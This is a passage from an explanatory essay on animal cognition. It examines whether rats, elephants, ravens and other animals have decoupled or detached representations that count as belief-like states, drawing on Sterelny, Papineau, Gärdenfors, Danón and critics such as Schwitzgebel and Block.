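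Papineau accepts that some of what a rat knows isn't decoupled. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson found that rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But they keep pressing if a brief flash comes before each delivery that comes without a press, as if they had judged that the flash caused those deliveries and the lever caused the rest. Sterelny denies that this causal knowledge is decoupled, because the rats have shown only one use for it, pressing levers. Papineau agrees and suggests an explanation. A rat registers the bell through a temporary change in its perceptual system, but its knowledge that pressing brings food may be only a readiness to press when hungry, which can't guide any other behaviour. A rat could then have belief-like states about its surroundings but not about causes.

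### Why only untrained combinations are decisive

The example of the rat with the bell, the lever and the chain is not quite conclusive, because a trainer could have taught the rat two separate habits, one for hearing the bell while hungry and one for hearing it while thirsty. The rat's need would then be just another part of the stimulus, and the objection from finer perception would apply again, with "bell while hungry" in place of "eagle nearby". The rat would meet Papineau's criterion as worded without having any state that registered the bell separately from its needs.

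Let *w* be a state of the world and *m* a motive. If the animal holds the two separately, then

action = *f*(*w*, *m*),

where one inner state registers *w* whatever the motive, another registers *m* whatever the world is like, and *f* is a general way of combining them. The alternative is that the animal stores a list of learned pairs, each with its own response:

(*w*₁, *m*₁) → *a*₁, (*w*₁, *m*₂) → *a*₂, and so on.

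The two hypotheses predict the same action for every pair on the list, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by watching the animal in situations it met in training. Their predictions can differ only when the animal meets a pair that isn't on the list.

The elephant walks towards a pool when thirsty and away from the pool when it has a calf to protect from lions. Suppose it has learned five of these six combinations.

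| | Thirsty | Protecting a calf |
|---|---|---|
| **Pool to the north** | Walks north | Walks south |
| **Pool to the east** | Walks east | Walks west |
| **Pool to the south** | Walks south | Never trained |

An elephant that combines separate states will walk north the first time it has a calf and registers a pool to the south. An elephant with a list has no response for this pair. It might borrow one from a similar pair, but none would take it north, because its other response to a southern pool is to walk south, and its other responses when protecting a calf are to walk south or west.

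The missing combination has to call for a different response from similar pairs, or an elephant with a list could get it right by reusing one of their responses. The combination also has to be new to the elephant's ancestors, because natural selection can add pairs to the list just as training can. One success could be luck, so an experimenter would want many. Lists also grow quickly. With 20 possible locations and five motives, a complete list needs 100 pairs, whereas an animal that holds facts and motives separately needs only 25 states and a way of combining them. The same experiment also works on an artificial agent if the experimenter can change its goal.

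### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists have run a version of this test on rats since 1981, when Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported that rats' lever pressing depended on the current value of the food it had earned. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with injections that caused illness, a procedure called outcome devaluation. They then returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food, so that the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now brought something they didn't want. A rat that had learned only to press on seeing the lever would press as much as before.

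A more recent experiment devalued food by letting rats eat their fill of it. In *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, rats learned to press one lever for sucrose and another for maltodextrin, a carbohydrate. The experimenters gave them one of these foods freely for an hour, then presented both levers for nine minutes without delivering any food. The rats pressed the lever for the food they had just eaten significantly less than the other one (*F*(1, 15) = 31.63, *p* < 0.001), but by the end of the nine minutes they were pressing both levers at a similarly low rate.

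*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports the same preference in all three groups of rats, regardless of drug treatment, in a five-minute test without food (*F*(1, 27) = 26.33, *p* < 0.001).

These results rule out simple stimulus-response learning for these rats. They also rule out a list whose only motive is general hunger, since a rat with such a list would have cut its pressing on both levers equally. There is less agreement about what the rats do instead. Dickinson favours a cognitive explanation, in which a rat acts on something like a belief about what pressing causes and a desire for the result. Sterelny thinks association is enough, provided rats have fairly specific drives and their learned responses depend on whether those drives are present. On this account, a rat full of sucrose no longer has a drive for sucrose, so it stops pressing the sucrose lever.

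Papineau agrees with Sterelny that the rats need not be reasoning. But he adds that if rats' responses depend on their drives in this way, then rats are capable of response-outcome learning and have decoupled representations by Papineau's criterion. Decoupling would then have evolved long before the great apes, which is awkward for Sterelny.

Devaluation alone is weak evidence against a list. If the list contained the pair "lever and sucrose drive", and the drive disappeared, the rat would stop pressing because nothing on the list applied. A new combination that made a rat respond more would be stronger evidence.

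Bernard Balleine, who often worked with Dickinson, found such a case in 1992. As *Animal emotion* describes it, he trained rats that were not short of food to press a lever for either protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution, both new to them. He then made some of them hungry and tested them all without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But another group had already tried one of the foods while hungry, and these rats did adjust their pressing to its higher value. They had not learned to press the lever while hungry, so a list of learned pairs doesn't explain the change. They seem to have combined what they learned in training about what pressing produced with what they learned separately about how good that food was when they were hungry.

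The rats that did not adjust had not yet learned what the food was worth when they were hungry, so hunger alone didn't make them press more. An animal can therefore fail on an untrained combination of fact and motive for lack of experience, even if it holds the two separately.

Evidence also comes from brain damage. In *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged a region of the rat's cortex involved in taste. The rats still learned to press a lever and pull a chain for food pellets or maltodextrin, but devaluation had less effect on them. We would expect this if rats store what an action produces separately from what the product is currently worth, and it is hard to explain if the value is built into each learned response.

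None of this shows that rats reason, because a rat could associate an action with an outcome, and the outcome with a value, without drawing any inference. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, warns against both overlooking associative explanations of complex behaviour and assuming that they are always better than cognitive ones. The choice between them matters little for Papineau's criterion, because an associative mechanism can also keep facts separate from motives. The amount of training matters more. According to *Investigating habits*, rats performed an action less once its outcome was devalued, if their training had not gone far beyond the point at which they learned the action. With much more practice, the action can become a habit that no longer depends on the outcome's value, so the same rat may use a representation flexibly at one stage and rigidly at another.

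### Are desires decoupled too?

Papineau takes motives for granted in his criterion, but Sterelny asks how they evolved and argues that his own account of belief-like states doesn't extend to them. As Spurrett sets out the argument, the parts of an animal's body all benefit from its survival and reproduction, so none gains by sending the others false signals. Over time, selection should make the body's signals of need clearer and more reliable. The animal's internal environment is therefore transparent, and simple mechanisms work well in it. An animal can rely on drives such as thirst, with a built-in ranking that settles conflicts between them.

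Sterelny contrasts drives with preferences, which represent goals in the outside world. *Drives and Preferences* (2005), a blog post about his book, discusses his example of social status in primates. The situations that raise an animal's status have no simple pattern of sensation in common, so a drive would have nothing to respond to. Sterelny thinks that hominids have some preferences and that a few other species may too. But he doubts that the preferences humans attribute to one another correspond even roughly to inner states.

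Spurrett replies that the inside of the body is less transparent than Sterelny supposes, because a signal can be unclear even when nothing has an interest in deceiving. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body. To register temperature, people have to combine signals from separate receptors for cold and warmth. The ratio of cold to warm receptors is about 8 to 1 on the nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. In Sterelny's terms, the body is translucent and some needs require robust tracking. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) adds that the body also contains some hostility, since genes in one individual can have conflicting interests and most large animals host other organisms.

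Even with perfect signals of need, an animal would still have to choose what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Most food also provides water, and each place to feed has its own dangers. A fixed ranking of drives handles such trade-offs badly. If thirst always outranked hunger, an elephant would choose 51 litres of water and no food over 50 litres and a full day's grazing. Spurrett thinks selection can favour preferences in a more modest sense than Sterelny's. These preferences are states that give each available action a value on a common scale, so that a large gain in food can make up for a small loss of water. Some evidence for such states comes from studies of eye movements, in which activity in the brain's map of possible targets varied with the reward the animal had learned to expect from each.

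Spurrett accepts that fixed arrangements work in some cases. Some sea slugs eat almost any animal matter, including the eggs of other sea slugs, but while laying their own eggs they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving. They don't need to assign their eggs any value to avoid eating them.

Papineau questions the distinction between drives and preferences itself. Sterelny holds that preferences, unlike drives, can do without immediate pleasant feelings, can be directed at the outside world, can be learned, and can be ranked so that several influence behaviour at once. Papineau doubts that any of these marks a clear division:

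- The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who had lost his emotional reactions to imagined outcomes and could spend half an hour on an everyday choice without making it. Even sophisticated wants seem to need feelings behind them.
- The male sex drive aims at fertilisation, which is a change in the outside world, whatever hormones turn the drive on and off.
- An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value passing the landmark. Many birds and mammals acquire new wants in this way.
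- Chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating to avoid detection, so two motives shape what they do. But any animal should be able to act on two motives at once if they don't require incompatible behaviour.

He concludes that apes differ from simpler animals in degree. They can want more things because they can represent more things.

This dispute is partly about words, since Spurrett allows that if Sterelny's drives represent the strength of needs, they do much the same job as preferences do in his account. The substantive question is how often a fixed ranking is good enough, and that will vary between species. Papineau's criterion doesn't depend on the answer, because thirst counts as a motivational state whether it is a drive or a preference. It does require that motives not be tied to particular movements. Thirst must be able to send the elephant north or south, depending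 on where the pool is. If it always produced the same movement, information about the pool would not affect what the elephant did.

In his later paper on the priority of preferences, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before belief-like states. An animal could choose well the way a model-free agent does, by learning a value for each action in each situation it can detect, where the situation includes the animal's own needs. Such an animal might shelter under a fruit tree when hot and climb it when hungry. This is the behavior Papineau's example requires, but Spurrett denies that the animal has anything like a belief. He thinks a belief-like state must at least be able to play a part in cognition when its cue is absent, and the animal in Papineau's example can see the tree the whole time.

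## Gärdenfors: representations of what is absent

Spurrett requires a belief-like state to be able to play a part in cognition when its cue is absent. This resembles the distinction that the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors drew in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995) between representations of what is here now and representations of what is not. He wanted to explain planning, deception and language, not to define belief. But his distinction suggests another possible mark of belief-like states, in addition to Sterelny's emphasis on the range of responses and Papineau's on the range of motives.

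### Cued and detached representations

For Gärdenfors, a representation adds information to what the senses supply. He contrasts a snake with a cat. A snake strikes a mouse using sight or heat, tracks the wounded mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch to swallow it. Even if the mouse dies in full view, the snake follows the scent trail to reach it. Each sense controls one stage of the hunt, and no state in the snake stands for the mouse throughout. A cat combines sight, hearing, smell and touch, and when a mouse runs behind a curtain, the cat expects it to come out on the other side. This expectation goes beyond what the cat senses, so it can be wrong.

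A cued representation stands for something in the animal's current surroundings, or for something that a recent situation has brought to mind. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and takes it for a mouse has a cued representation. So does a cat waiting outside a hole that a mouse has just run into, even though it can't see the mouse. A detached representation stands for something that is neither present nor brought to mind by a recent situation. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips off its leaves and comes back to fish for termites with it. He thinks this can't be explained unless the chimpanzee had a detached representation of a stick and its use.

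The chimpanzee in the example has just been at the termite hill, and the sight of the hill may have prompted it to think of a stick. Strictly by the definition, its representation of the stick would then be cued rather than detached. *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals* (Danón 2022) describes a better case. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle arrive at termite nests already carrying the tools they need, one stick to puncture the ground and another to fish through the hole, so they must have picked up or made these tools somewhere else. Gärdenfors himself says that detachment comes in degrees, with no sharp line between cued and detached representations.

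### The inner environment

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head before acting. Gärdenfors develops this idea with the concept of an inner environment, the system of all an animal's detached representations, including the relations between them. In a companion paper, *Speaking About the Inner Environment* (1995), he describes it loosely as everything the animal can actively "think" about, though the animal need not be aware of it.

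A monkey that tries out a jump in its inner environment can discover, without falling, that the jump is too long. This helps only if the inner environment matches the outer one. A monkey that imagines a branch where there is none soon dies, so selection should keep the two in reasonable agreement. Gärdenfors suggests testing whether an animal has an inner environment for space by removing an obstacle and seeing whether the animal takes the new shortcut. He credits rats with spatial maps of this kind and thinks that birds have something similar, but not reptiles. He suggests that inner environments appeared roughly when mammals did, but calls this "a wild guess".

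On the criterion Gärdenfors adopts, an animal plans if it represents a starting situation and a goal and can work out a series of actions that leads from one to the other. Its representations of the goal and the actions must be detached, or it has no choice about what to do. Gärdenfors calls planning for present needs immediate planning, as when a hungry chimpanzee makes a termite stick. He calls planning for needs the animal does not yet have anticipatory planning. A person who builds a shelter in summer because winter will be cold is planning in this second way, and must also have a detached representation of the future need.

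In 1995 Gärdenfors found no evidence that any other species could do this. He argues that even a squirrel storing nuts for winter is not planning, because if someone fills its stores, it goes on gathering until the urge passes.

Gärdenfors applies the same reasoning to deception. A partridge that feigns a broken wing leads a fox away from her chicks, but he sees no evidence that she represents what the fox thinks, so he concludes that she does not intend to fool it. He holds that an intentional deceiver's inner environment must contain some representation of the victim's. The deception that makes an environment hostile in Sterelny's sense is much broader, since a predator can lure fireflies with a false flash without representing anything about their minds. Gärdenfors predicts that intentional deception evolved after planning. Most of the evidence for such deception in chimpanzees and baboons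 was anecdotal when he wrote.

In Gärdenfors's account, language also depends on detached representations. A signal refers to something cued, whereas a symbol refers to something in the inner environment. Honeybees' dances give the location of nectar in some detail, but they are signals, because bees dance only when coming from or going to a particular place. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers taught to use symbols, mostly used them to make requests about things around him. By contrast, two prisoners in a dark cell can talk about life on a sunny Pacific island.

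### Ravens that choose a tool for later

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens can prepare for the future without relying on an instinct like the squirrel's. They used two tasks that ravens don't perform in the wild. According to the broadcaster KQED, five birds learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone through a tube. They also learned to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. Before the tests, the ravens had five minutes to handle some other objects, which never brought a reward.

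In the first experiment, the ravens chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so a bird choosing at random would be right 25% of the time. They had to wait 15 minutes to use what they had chosen. There were 14 trials with the stone and 36 with the bottle cap. Another experiment, with six trials for each object, lengthened the wait to 17 hours. A third added a small piece of food that the ravens could eat at once, which lowered the chance level to 20%. National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017) reports that the ravens passed up the poorer food and took the tool or token over 70% of the time.

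Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens can plan flexibly for events they can't currently perceive. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that the birds may only have learned to value the stone and the bottle cap. His explanation is conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. A rabbit that has often heard a click before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click. In Lind's model, an animal updates the learned value *w* of whatever it perceives according to what comes next:

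change in *w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*),

where *u*′ is the inborn value of the next thing the animal perceives, *w*′ is that thing's learned value, and α is the speed of learning. Lind sets α at 0.2, the value of the good food at 6 and that of the poorer food at 2.

Suppose the raven takes the stone, then sees the box, then gets the good food, and that the stone and box start with no value. On the first trial, the box gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and the stone gains nothing, because the box had no value when the raven reached it. On the second trial, the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. If we leave out the small cost that Lind assigns to each action, the stone is worth about 3 after eight trials, the minimum number in the ravens' training with the stone. The ravens had 35 trials with the bottle cap, after which the cap would be worth almost 6 if trained in the same way. Both values are higher than that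 of the poorer food, so a bird can learn to pass up that food without thinking about the future.

Lind simulated 500 animals in this way. Like the ravens, the simulated animals preferred the useful objects and passed up the poorer food, but they did less well with the stone. A simpler version of the model, in which only an action's immediate result could strengthen it, failed to reproduce the ravens' choices. The explanation therefore requires conditioned reinforcement but not mental simulation of the future. In Gärdenfors's terms, a cued representation would be enough, because the stone is in front of the raven when it chooses.

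Lind concludes that we cannot rule out an associative explanation, so the ravens may still have been planning. One problem is that correct choices led to food throughout the tests, so the birds could keep learning. He recommends testing animals without rewards, as experimenters do when they devalue a rat's food. *Great apes can defer exchange*, which reports a similar task with chimpanzees and orangutans, acknowledges that the apes may have chosen an object because it had been so heavily rewarded.

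A crow's choice of object would be harder to explain by the object's overall value if the right choice depended on the upcoming task. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They report that the crows planned for specific future events. The crows might still have chosen correctly by associating the sight of an apparatus with a particular tool.

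Even if the ravens did plan, the experiment doesn't show anticipatory planning as Gärdenfors defines it. A raven that takes the stone may already want the food, so it may be preparing for a future opportunity but not for a future need. Experiments on food-storing birds come closer to showing it. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays appear to plan for needs that differ from their current ones, contrary to the hypothesis that only humans can do so. The review adds that critics doubt whether such experiments show true foresight, and that some of the work on animal planning has failed to replicate.

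### Detached and decoupled are different properties

Ganson notes in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* that a representation can be decoupled without being detached. Ganson calls a representation decoupled when it doesn't depend on one specific stimulus, which is not Sterelny's sense of the word. The point also holds in Sterelny's sense, since a single percept of Papineau's fruit tree can serve several behaviours but is still cued, because the tree is in view.

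A representation can also be detached without being decoupled, because Gärdenfors's definition allows a memory of an absent thing to serve only one behaviour. Even the chimpanzee's representation of a stick would be detached but not decoupled if the chimpanzee could use it only to prepare for termite fishing, and never to reach fruit or threaten a rival. Gärdenfors's shortcut test would probably miss such a memory, because an animal passes only by using what it remembers in a new way.

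The word "cued" applies both when an animal perceives a thing and when it perceives only a sign of it, so each case has its own row in the table.

| | Guides one behaviour | Guides several behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| **Cued, thing present** | Cockroach fleeing the gust from a toad's strike | Animal that sees a fruit tree and uses it for shade or food |
| **Cued, thing absent** | Animal that prepares for winter after a frosty night | Person who sees dark clouds and fetches an umbrella or brings in the washing |
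| **Detached** | Chimpanzee that could use its representation of a stick only for termite fishing (hypothetical) | Elephant that remembers a distant pool unprompted, and either goes there to drink or keeps its calf away |

Danón discusses Millikan's example of an animal that prepares for winter after a frosty night. Winter may be weeks away, but the animal could have only a detection system. Representing something absent is therefore weak evidence of a belief-like state unless one also knows what triggered the representation and what else it can do.

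### Thought without a stimulus

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp makes independence from current stimuli central to her account of concepts. In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Camp (2009) holds that humans can combine concepts spontaneously, such as the concept of a certain gull and the concept of being dangerous, whatever is happening around them. Many other animals, in her view, can combine concepts only when a suitable stimulus affects them, so they are merely "passive reactors".

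Danón divides each of Camp's two kinds in half, which gives four grades of conceptual recombination:

- An animal with the narrowest ability combines concepts only when it perceives that the combination is true here and now. Danón's examples are avocets and stilts, two kinds of shorebird. Those with eggs react more aggressively to gulls, which eat eggs, while those with chicks react more aggressively to herons, which eat chicks.
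- An animal with a somewhat broader ability can represent something elsewhere, or in the past or future, but only when it perceives a sign of it. A hen that hears a cockerel's food call approaches even when she can't see the food, and is more likely to do so if the call indicates food she prefers.
- Animals capable of "lean" spontaneous recombination need no such sign, but can represent only what they have experienced or what they represent innately. Great apes watched an experimenter hide frozen juice and a grape. Five minutes later they preferred to look for the juice, but after an hour, when it would have melted, they preferred the grape.
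- Animals capable of "robust" spontaneous recombination can also represent things they have never met. A New Caledonian crow was trying to lift a bucket of food out of a pipe after her companion had taken the hooked wire. She bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used that, though she had no previous training with material that bends.

Danón discusses cued representations alongside the narrowest grade, but Gärdenfors's definition of them also covers the hen, because a call has just triggered her representation of the food. Unlike Gärdenfors, Danón thus distinguishes whether the represented thing is absent from whether anything present indicates it.

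The examples of spontaneous recombination are less secure. The hiding places might have reminded the apes of what was in them. The crow had chosen between hooked and straight wires in earlier trials, so a hooked wire was not new to her, though making one from a straight wire apparently was. Danón presents her cases as plausible illustrations and concedes that the examples of animal creativity are controversial.

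### How free from a trigger?

Human memories usually have prompts as well; the smell of a soup may remind someone of their grandmother's kitchen. If any prompt made a representation cued, people would have few detached representations. But if prompts never made a representation cued, even a hen that thought of unseen food only on hearing a call would have detached representations. Quilty-Dunn, a philosopher who rejects stimulus-independence as a condition on concepts, remarks that it isn't entirely clear how to understand dependence on a stimulus.

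One possible solution is to consider how many different things can evoke a representation. A photograph, a cousin's name or a wish to cook the same soup could also remind the person of the kitchen, whereas the hen, as far as Danón's example shows, needs the call. Detachment would then be a matter of degree, as Gärdenfors allowed, and a detached representation would not depend on any single prompt.

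Gärdenfors's definition mentions only the external situation, so an elephant can have a detached representation of a distant pool even if the prompt comes from inside its body, as when thirst reminds it of the pool. Camp counts thirst as a stimulus too, and thinks that even a passive reactor can represent what would satisfy its thirst. Must the elephant also be able to think of the pool when it isn't thirsty, or is it enough that it can do so when no water is in sight?

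## Critics who reject decoupling as the mark of belief

Sterelny and Papineau disagree about how many animals have decoupled representations, but both treat such representations as something like beliefs. Christensen thinks nearly every animal has them, which would make them a poor sign of belief. Ganson thinks a state can represent the world even if it drives nothing but a reflex. Other philosophers hold that only a creature's behaviour, or its behaviour and experience together, can determine what it believes, not its internal workings.

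### Does nearly every animal have decoupled representations?

In *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen argues that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, doesn't capture belief-like representation. Christensen also argues, against Sterelny, that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. If so, it evolved about as early as the nervous system, hundreds of millions of years before the great apes.

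A hypothetical worm shows how both claims could be true. Suppose one nerve cell in its head registers touch. When touched, the worm backs away if it is crawling, stops swallowing if it is feeding, and carries on if it is laying eggs. The cell's activity tracks touch and doesn't have the function of controlling any one of these responses, so it fits Sterelny's definition. It even fits Papineau's criterion as worded, because the worm's response depends on what it is trying to do. But few people would say that the worm believes anything. Artificial networks raise the same difficulty, because one unit's activation usually feeds into many units in the next layer.

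In a thesis defending Sterelny, Walmsley (2022) argues that the account does not need major revision. Sterelny could reply that he describes decoupled representation as "very" broad-banded response, and three fixed reactions are not very broad. Papineau could ask whether the worm would respond suitably to touch in a situation for which neither evolution nor learning had prepared it. Both replies set a stricter standard than the original definitions. Walmsley concedes that Sterelny gives few details of the continuity between simple and complex control of behaviour, and expands that part of the account.

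Christensen thinks that some of the key ideas in Sterelny's approach are right or nearly right. In a 2008 research project, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, he noted that researchers often define cognition as whatever behaviour associative learning can't explain, and that they disagree about what kind of information processing marks the emergence of cognition. His own candidate was model-based representation. For example, an elephant with a model of its terrain could work out a detour the first time a landslide blocked its path to the pool. The worm has several responses to touch but no model from which to derive a new one. A test based on this idea would examine how an animal arrives at its responses as well as how many it has.

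### Are there any detection systems?

Kathleen Akins and Simon Pollon object to Sterelny's account of detection systems. Walmsley reports their argument that these systems leave much of even the most basic behaviour unexplained. Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019) develops this objection using simple organisms such as *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga, and *Daphnia*, a water flea. He argues that they move towards the best overall place, given several features that often compete, rather than having a separate response for each feature they register.

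Suppose that a water flea gains 6 units from feeding at the surface of a pond, 5 units halfway down and 1 unit at the bottom. The danger from fish reduces this gain by 5 units at the surface, 2 halfway down and none at the bottom. The flea does best halfway down, where its net gain is 3 units, compared with 1 at the surface or the bottom. A detection system that sent it up whenever it sensed food would take it too high, and one that sent it down whenever it sensed light would take it too low. Together, the two responses might hold it near the middle, but its movement would then depend at every moment on the balance between them.

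Sterelny's two additions to the detection system, robust tracking and response breadth, don't describe this behaviour well either. The water flea registers two features of the pond, not one feature through two cues, so this isn't robust tracking. Both features affect the same behaviour, swimming up or down, so it isn't response breadth. Walmsley accepts that control often involves this kind of ongoing coordination, and adds it to the account. He also accepts that the boundary between input and output is sometimes less distinct than Sterelny suggests.

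Pollon also finds Sterelny's evolutionary history empirically implausible. He reads it as a history in which many lineages begin with the same simple kind of system and pass through the same stages under the same broad selection pressure. He may be right, but the objection does little to weaken the case for decoupling as a mark of belief, because Sterelny defines a decoupled representation by what it does, not by what it evolved from. One can compare an elephant's information about a pool with an idealised detection system even if no ancestor of the elephant had one.

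### Can the state behind a reflex represent anything?

Certain molluscs shut their shells by reflex when the light suddenly disappears, which often means that a predator is overhead. Ganson uses this example in a dispute between "liberals" and "chauvinists" about representation. Chauvinists hold that we should explain behaviour by representations only when it doesn't depend on one specific stimulus. Liberals think that the mollusc's sensory state can both represent a predator and trigger the closing of the shell.

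Both sides agree that a representation must do more than link a cause to its effect. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives the example of an opera singer whose voice breaks a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but that meaning may have nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Chauvinists suspect that the information in a reflex likewise plays no part in explaining the response.

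Dretske gave a strong argument for this suspicion. Suppose that a predator with an inborn aversion to the bright colours of poisonous frogs becomes isolated in a place where the only brightly coloured frogs are harmless mimics. Its visual state no longer carries information about poison, but the predator still avoids the frogs, so the information seems to make no difference to what it does. By contrast, a predator that had learned to avoid the colours of wasps by being stung would usually stop avoiding them eventually if those colours no longer predicted stings.

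Ganson replies that the information explains whether the behaviour succeeds, even if it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurs. Suppose that 90 out of 100 brightly coloured frogs are poisonous. A predator that avoids them is right 90% of the time. If it moves to a place where only 10 in 100 are poisonous, it is right 10% of the time and passes up 90 safe meals. Its eyes, nerves and muscles work as before. Only how well the colour indicates poison has changed, and that explains why the predator now does badly.

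William Ramsey, another philosopher, compared such sensory states to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, so its movement carries information about the trigger, but its job is only to make the gun fire. Ganson answers that the success of the mollusc's reflex, unlike that of the gun, depends on a correlation with something further away. In a habitat without predators, the shell would still close in the dark, but every closure would be a false alarm.

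A gun connected to a tripwire to shoot burglars is a harder case. If only cats visited the house, the trap would work just as it was built to and still fail at its purpose. So by Ganson's test, its mechanism seems to carry information about burglars much as the mollusc's sensory state carries information about predators. Someone with a liberal view of representation could accept this. Dretske said that the designer of a thermostat chooses a metal strip because it carries information about room temperature. But if a tripwire can represent a burglar, a state needs much more than representation to be a belief.

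Ganson also appeals to biology. When some tiger moths hear the calls of a hunting bat, they emit ultrasonic clicks that scramble the returning echoes. Sensory biologists explain this response by the information the moth receives, even though the response is inborn and highly specific. The explanation is useful, but that doesn't settle whether the moth represents the bat. As Ganson acknowledges, the philosopher Tyler Burge accepts that the moth registers information but thinks biologists can explain its behaviour without supposing that it has accurate or inaccurate states.

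Even if Ganson is right about representation, decoupling could still be a condition on belief. A liberal about representation can say that the mollusc represents a predator but doesn't believe that one is there, because its sensory state can only make the shell close. Ganson's argument counts against Sterelny's earlier view that representing a feature requires several channels, but not against his later definition of decoupled representation, which doesn't mention the number of cues.

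Rupert draws a similar distinction. He takes no position on whether ordinary detectors represent anything, but sets three conditions for a *mental* representation. It must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It must help guide that behaviour partly through its relation to what it stands for. And it must have acquired this role through distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, which trains a neural network by adjusting each weight according to its contribution to the network's errors. A theory of belief could start with a liberal view of representation and add decoupling as a further condition.

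### Belief without an inner marker

A more radical objection is that an account of belief needs no condition on inner mechanisms. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, argues that what someone believes depends entirely on "superficial" facts about them, which don't include the structure of their brain. For a strict behaviourist, the superficial facts are how the person acts and would act. Schwitzgebel adds what the person would consciously experience, and tendencies such as drawing a conclusion or forming an intention.

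Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who has it will usually refuse to wear them, feel revolted by them and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. The pattern allows for exceptions, such as wearing them to put off an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Some mechanism in the brain makes a person extraverted, but anyone with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, whatever mechanism produced them.

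He argues from two imagined cases. If an alien had all the tendencies of a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, we would naturally say that it had the same belief, however different it was inside. And if a creature resembled us inside as closely as possible but had none of those tendencies, we would say that it lacked the belief. Sterelny could agree about the second case, because a state that never affected the creature's choices would not be available to guide many kinds of behaviour. The first case is a more serious challenge, because an alien might have the right tendencies without any single state behind them.

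Schwitzgebel also asks why we care what people believe. Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan acts, feels and reasons in the same way through a different inner mechanism. If philosophers insisted that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We would use that word when choosing a present for either of them, so Schwitzgebel thinks it would express the more useful concept, the one we should have meant by "belief" all along.

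This argument is convincing about presents but less so about explanation. Someone who wants to know why Trina's opinion affects her shopping, her friendships and her jokes may care whether a single state underlies all three. Schwitzgebel reports that some philosophers call superficialism unscientific because it neglects such questions. He replies that studying human mechanisms is worthwhile but gives us a science of human belief, which may not apply to aliens or machines. This reply has less force against decoupling than against a theory tied to human brains, because decoupling concerns what a state does rather than what it is made of.

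In *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, Andrews and Radenovic say that most people who study animal cognition assume that beliefs are representations, and they question that assumption. If beliefs aren't representations, they argue, researchers need different questions and methods, and should begin by studying animals in their normal social and ecological surroundings. For example, a researcher might test for an inner state in a laboratory by giving an elephant an unfamiliar choice between two buckets. Andrews and Radenovic would start with how elephants deal with water, lions and one another.

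Interpretationists, whom Schwitzgebel also counts as superficialists, take the point of view of someone trying to make sense of a creature's behaviour. The interpreter assumes that the creature is largely rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predicts that it will act accordingly. An interpreter who sees a thirsty elephant heading north might suppose it believes there is water there. If this leads to good predictions about what the elephant will do when it finds the pool dry, or when lions arrive, then on this view the elephant has the belief. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, regarded beliefs as more than useful fictions. He thought an interpreter picks out real patterns in behaviour, which someone who looked only at the mechanism would miss.

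In practice these views often agree with Sterelny's. The cockroach runs from gusts but shows no other sign of registering a toad, so it lacks the wide range of tendencies that Schwitzgebel requires. An interpreter will also predict its behaviour better by assuming that it runs from moving air than by assuming that it believes a predator is near. The views disagree most clearly about a system that has all the right behaviour but no decoupled representation behind that behaviour.

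### The machine with a huge look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block made a system of this kind famous. A version adapted to the present example is a mechanical elephant that contains only sensors, motors and a table. Each entry in the table lists one possible history of everything the sensors have registered, including signals from inside the machine, and gives the next movement. The machine finds the entry that matches its history and makes that movement. Its builders chose the movement in each entry to match what a real elephant would do.

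A table like this only has to be conceivable to test what belief consists in, though it would be far too large to build. If the sensors could distinguish only 100 situations each minute, a machine that ran for 20 minutes would need 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, entries for the final minute alone. Writing them at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10²³ years.

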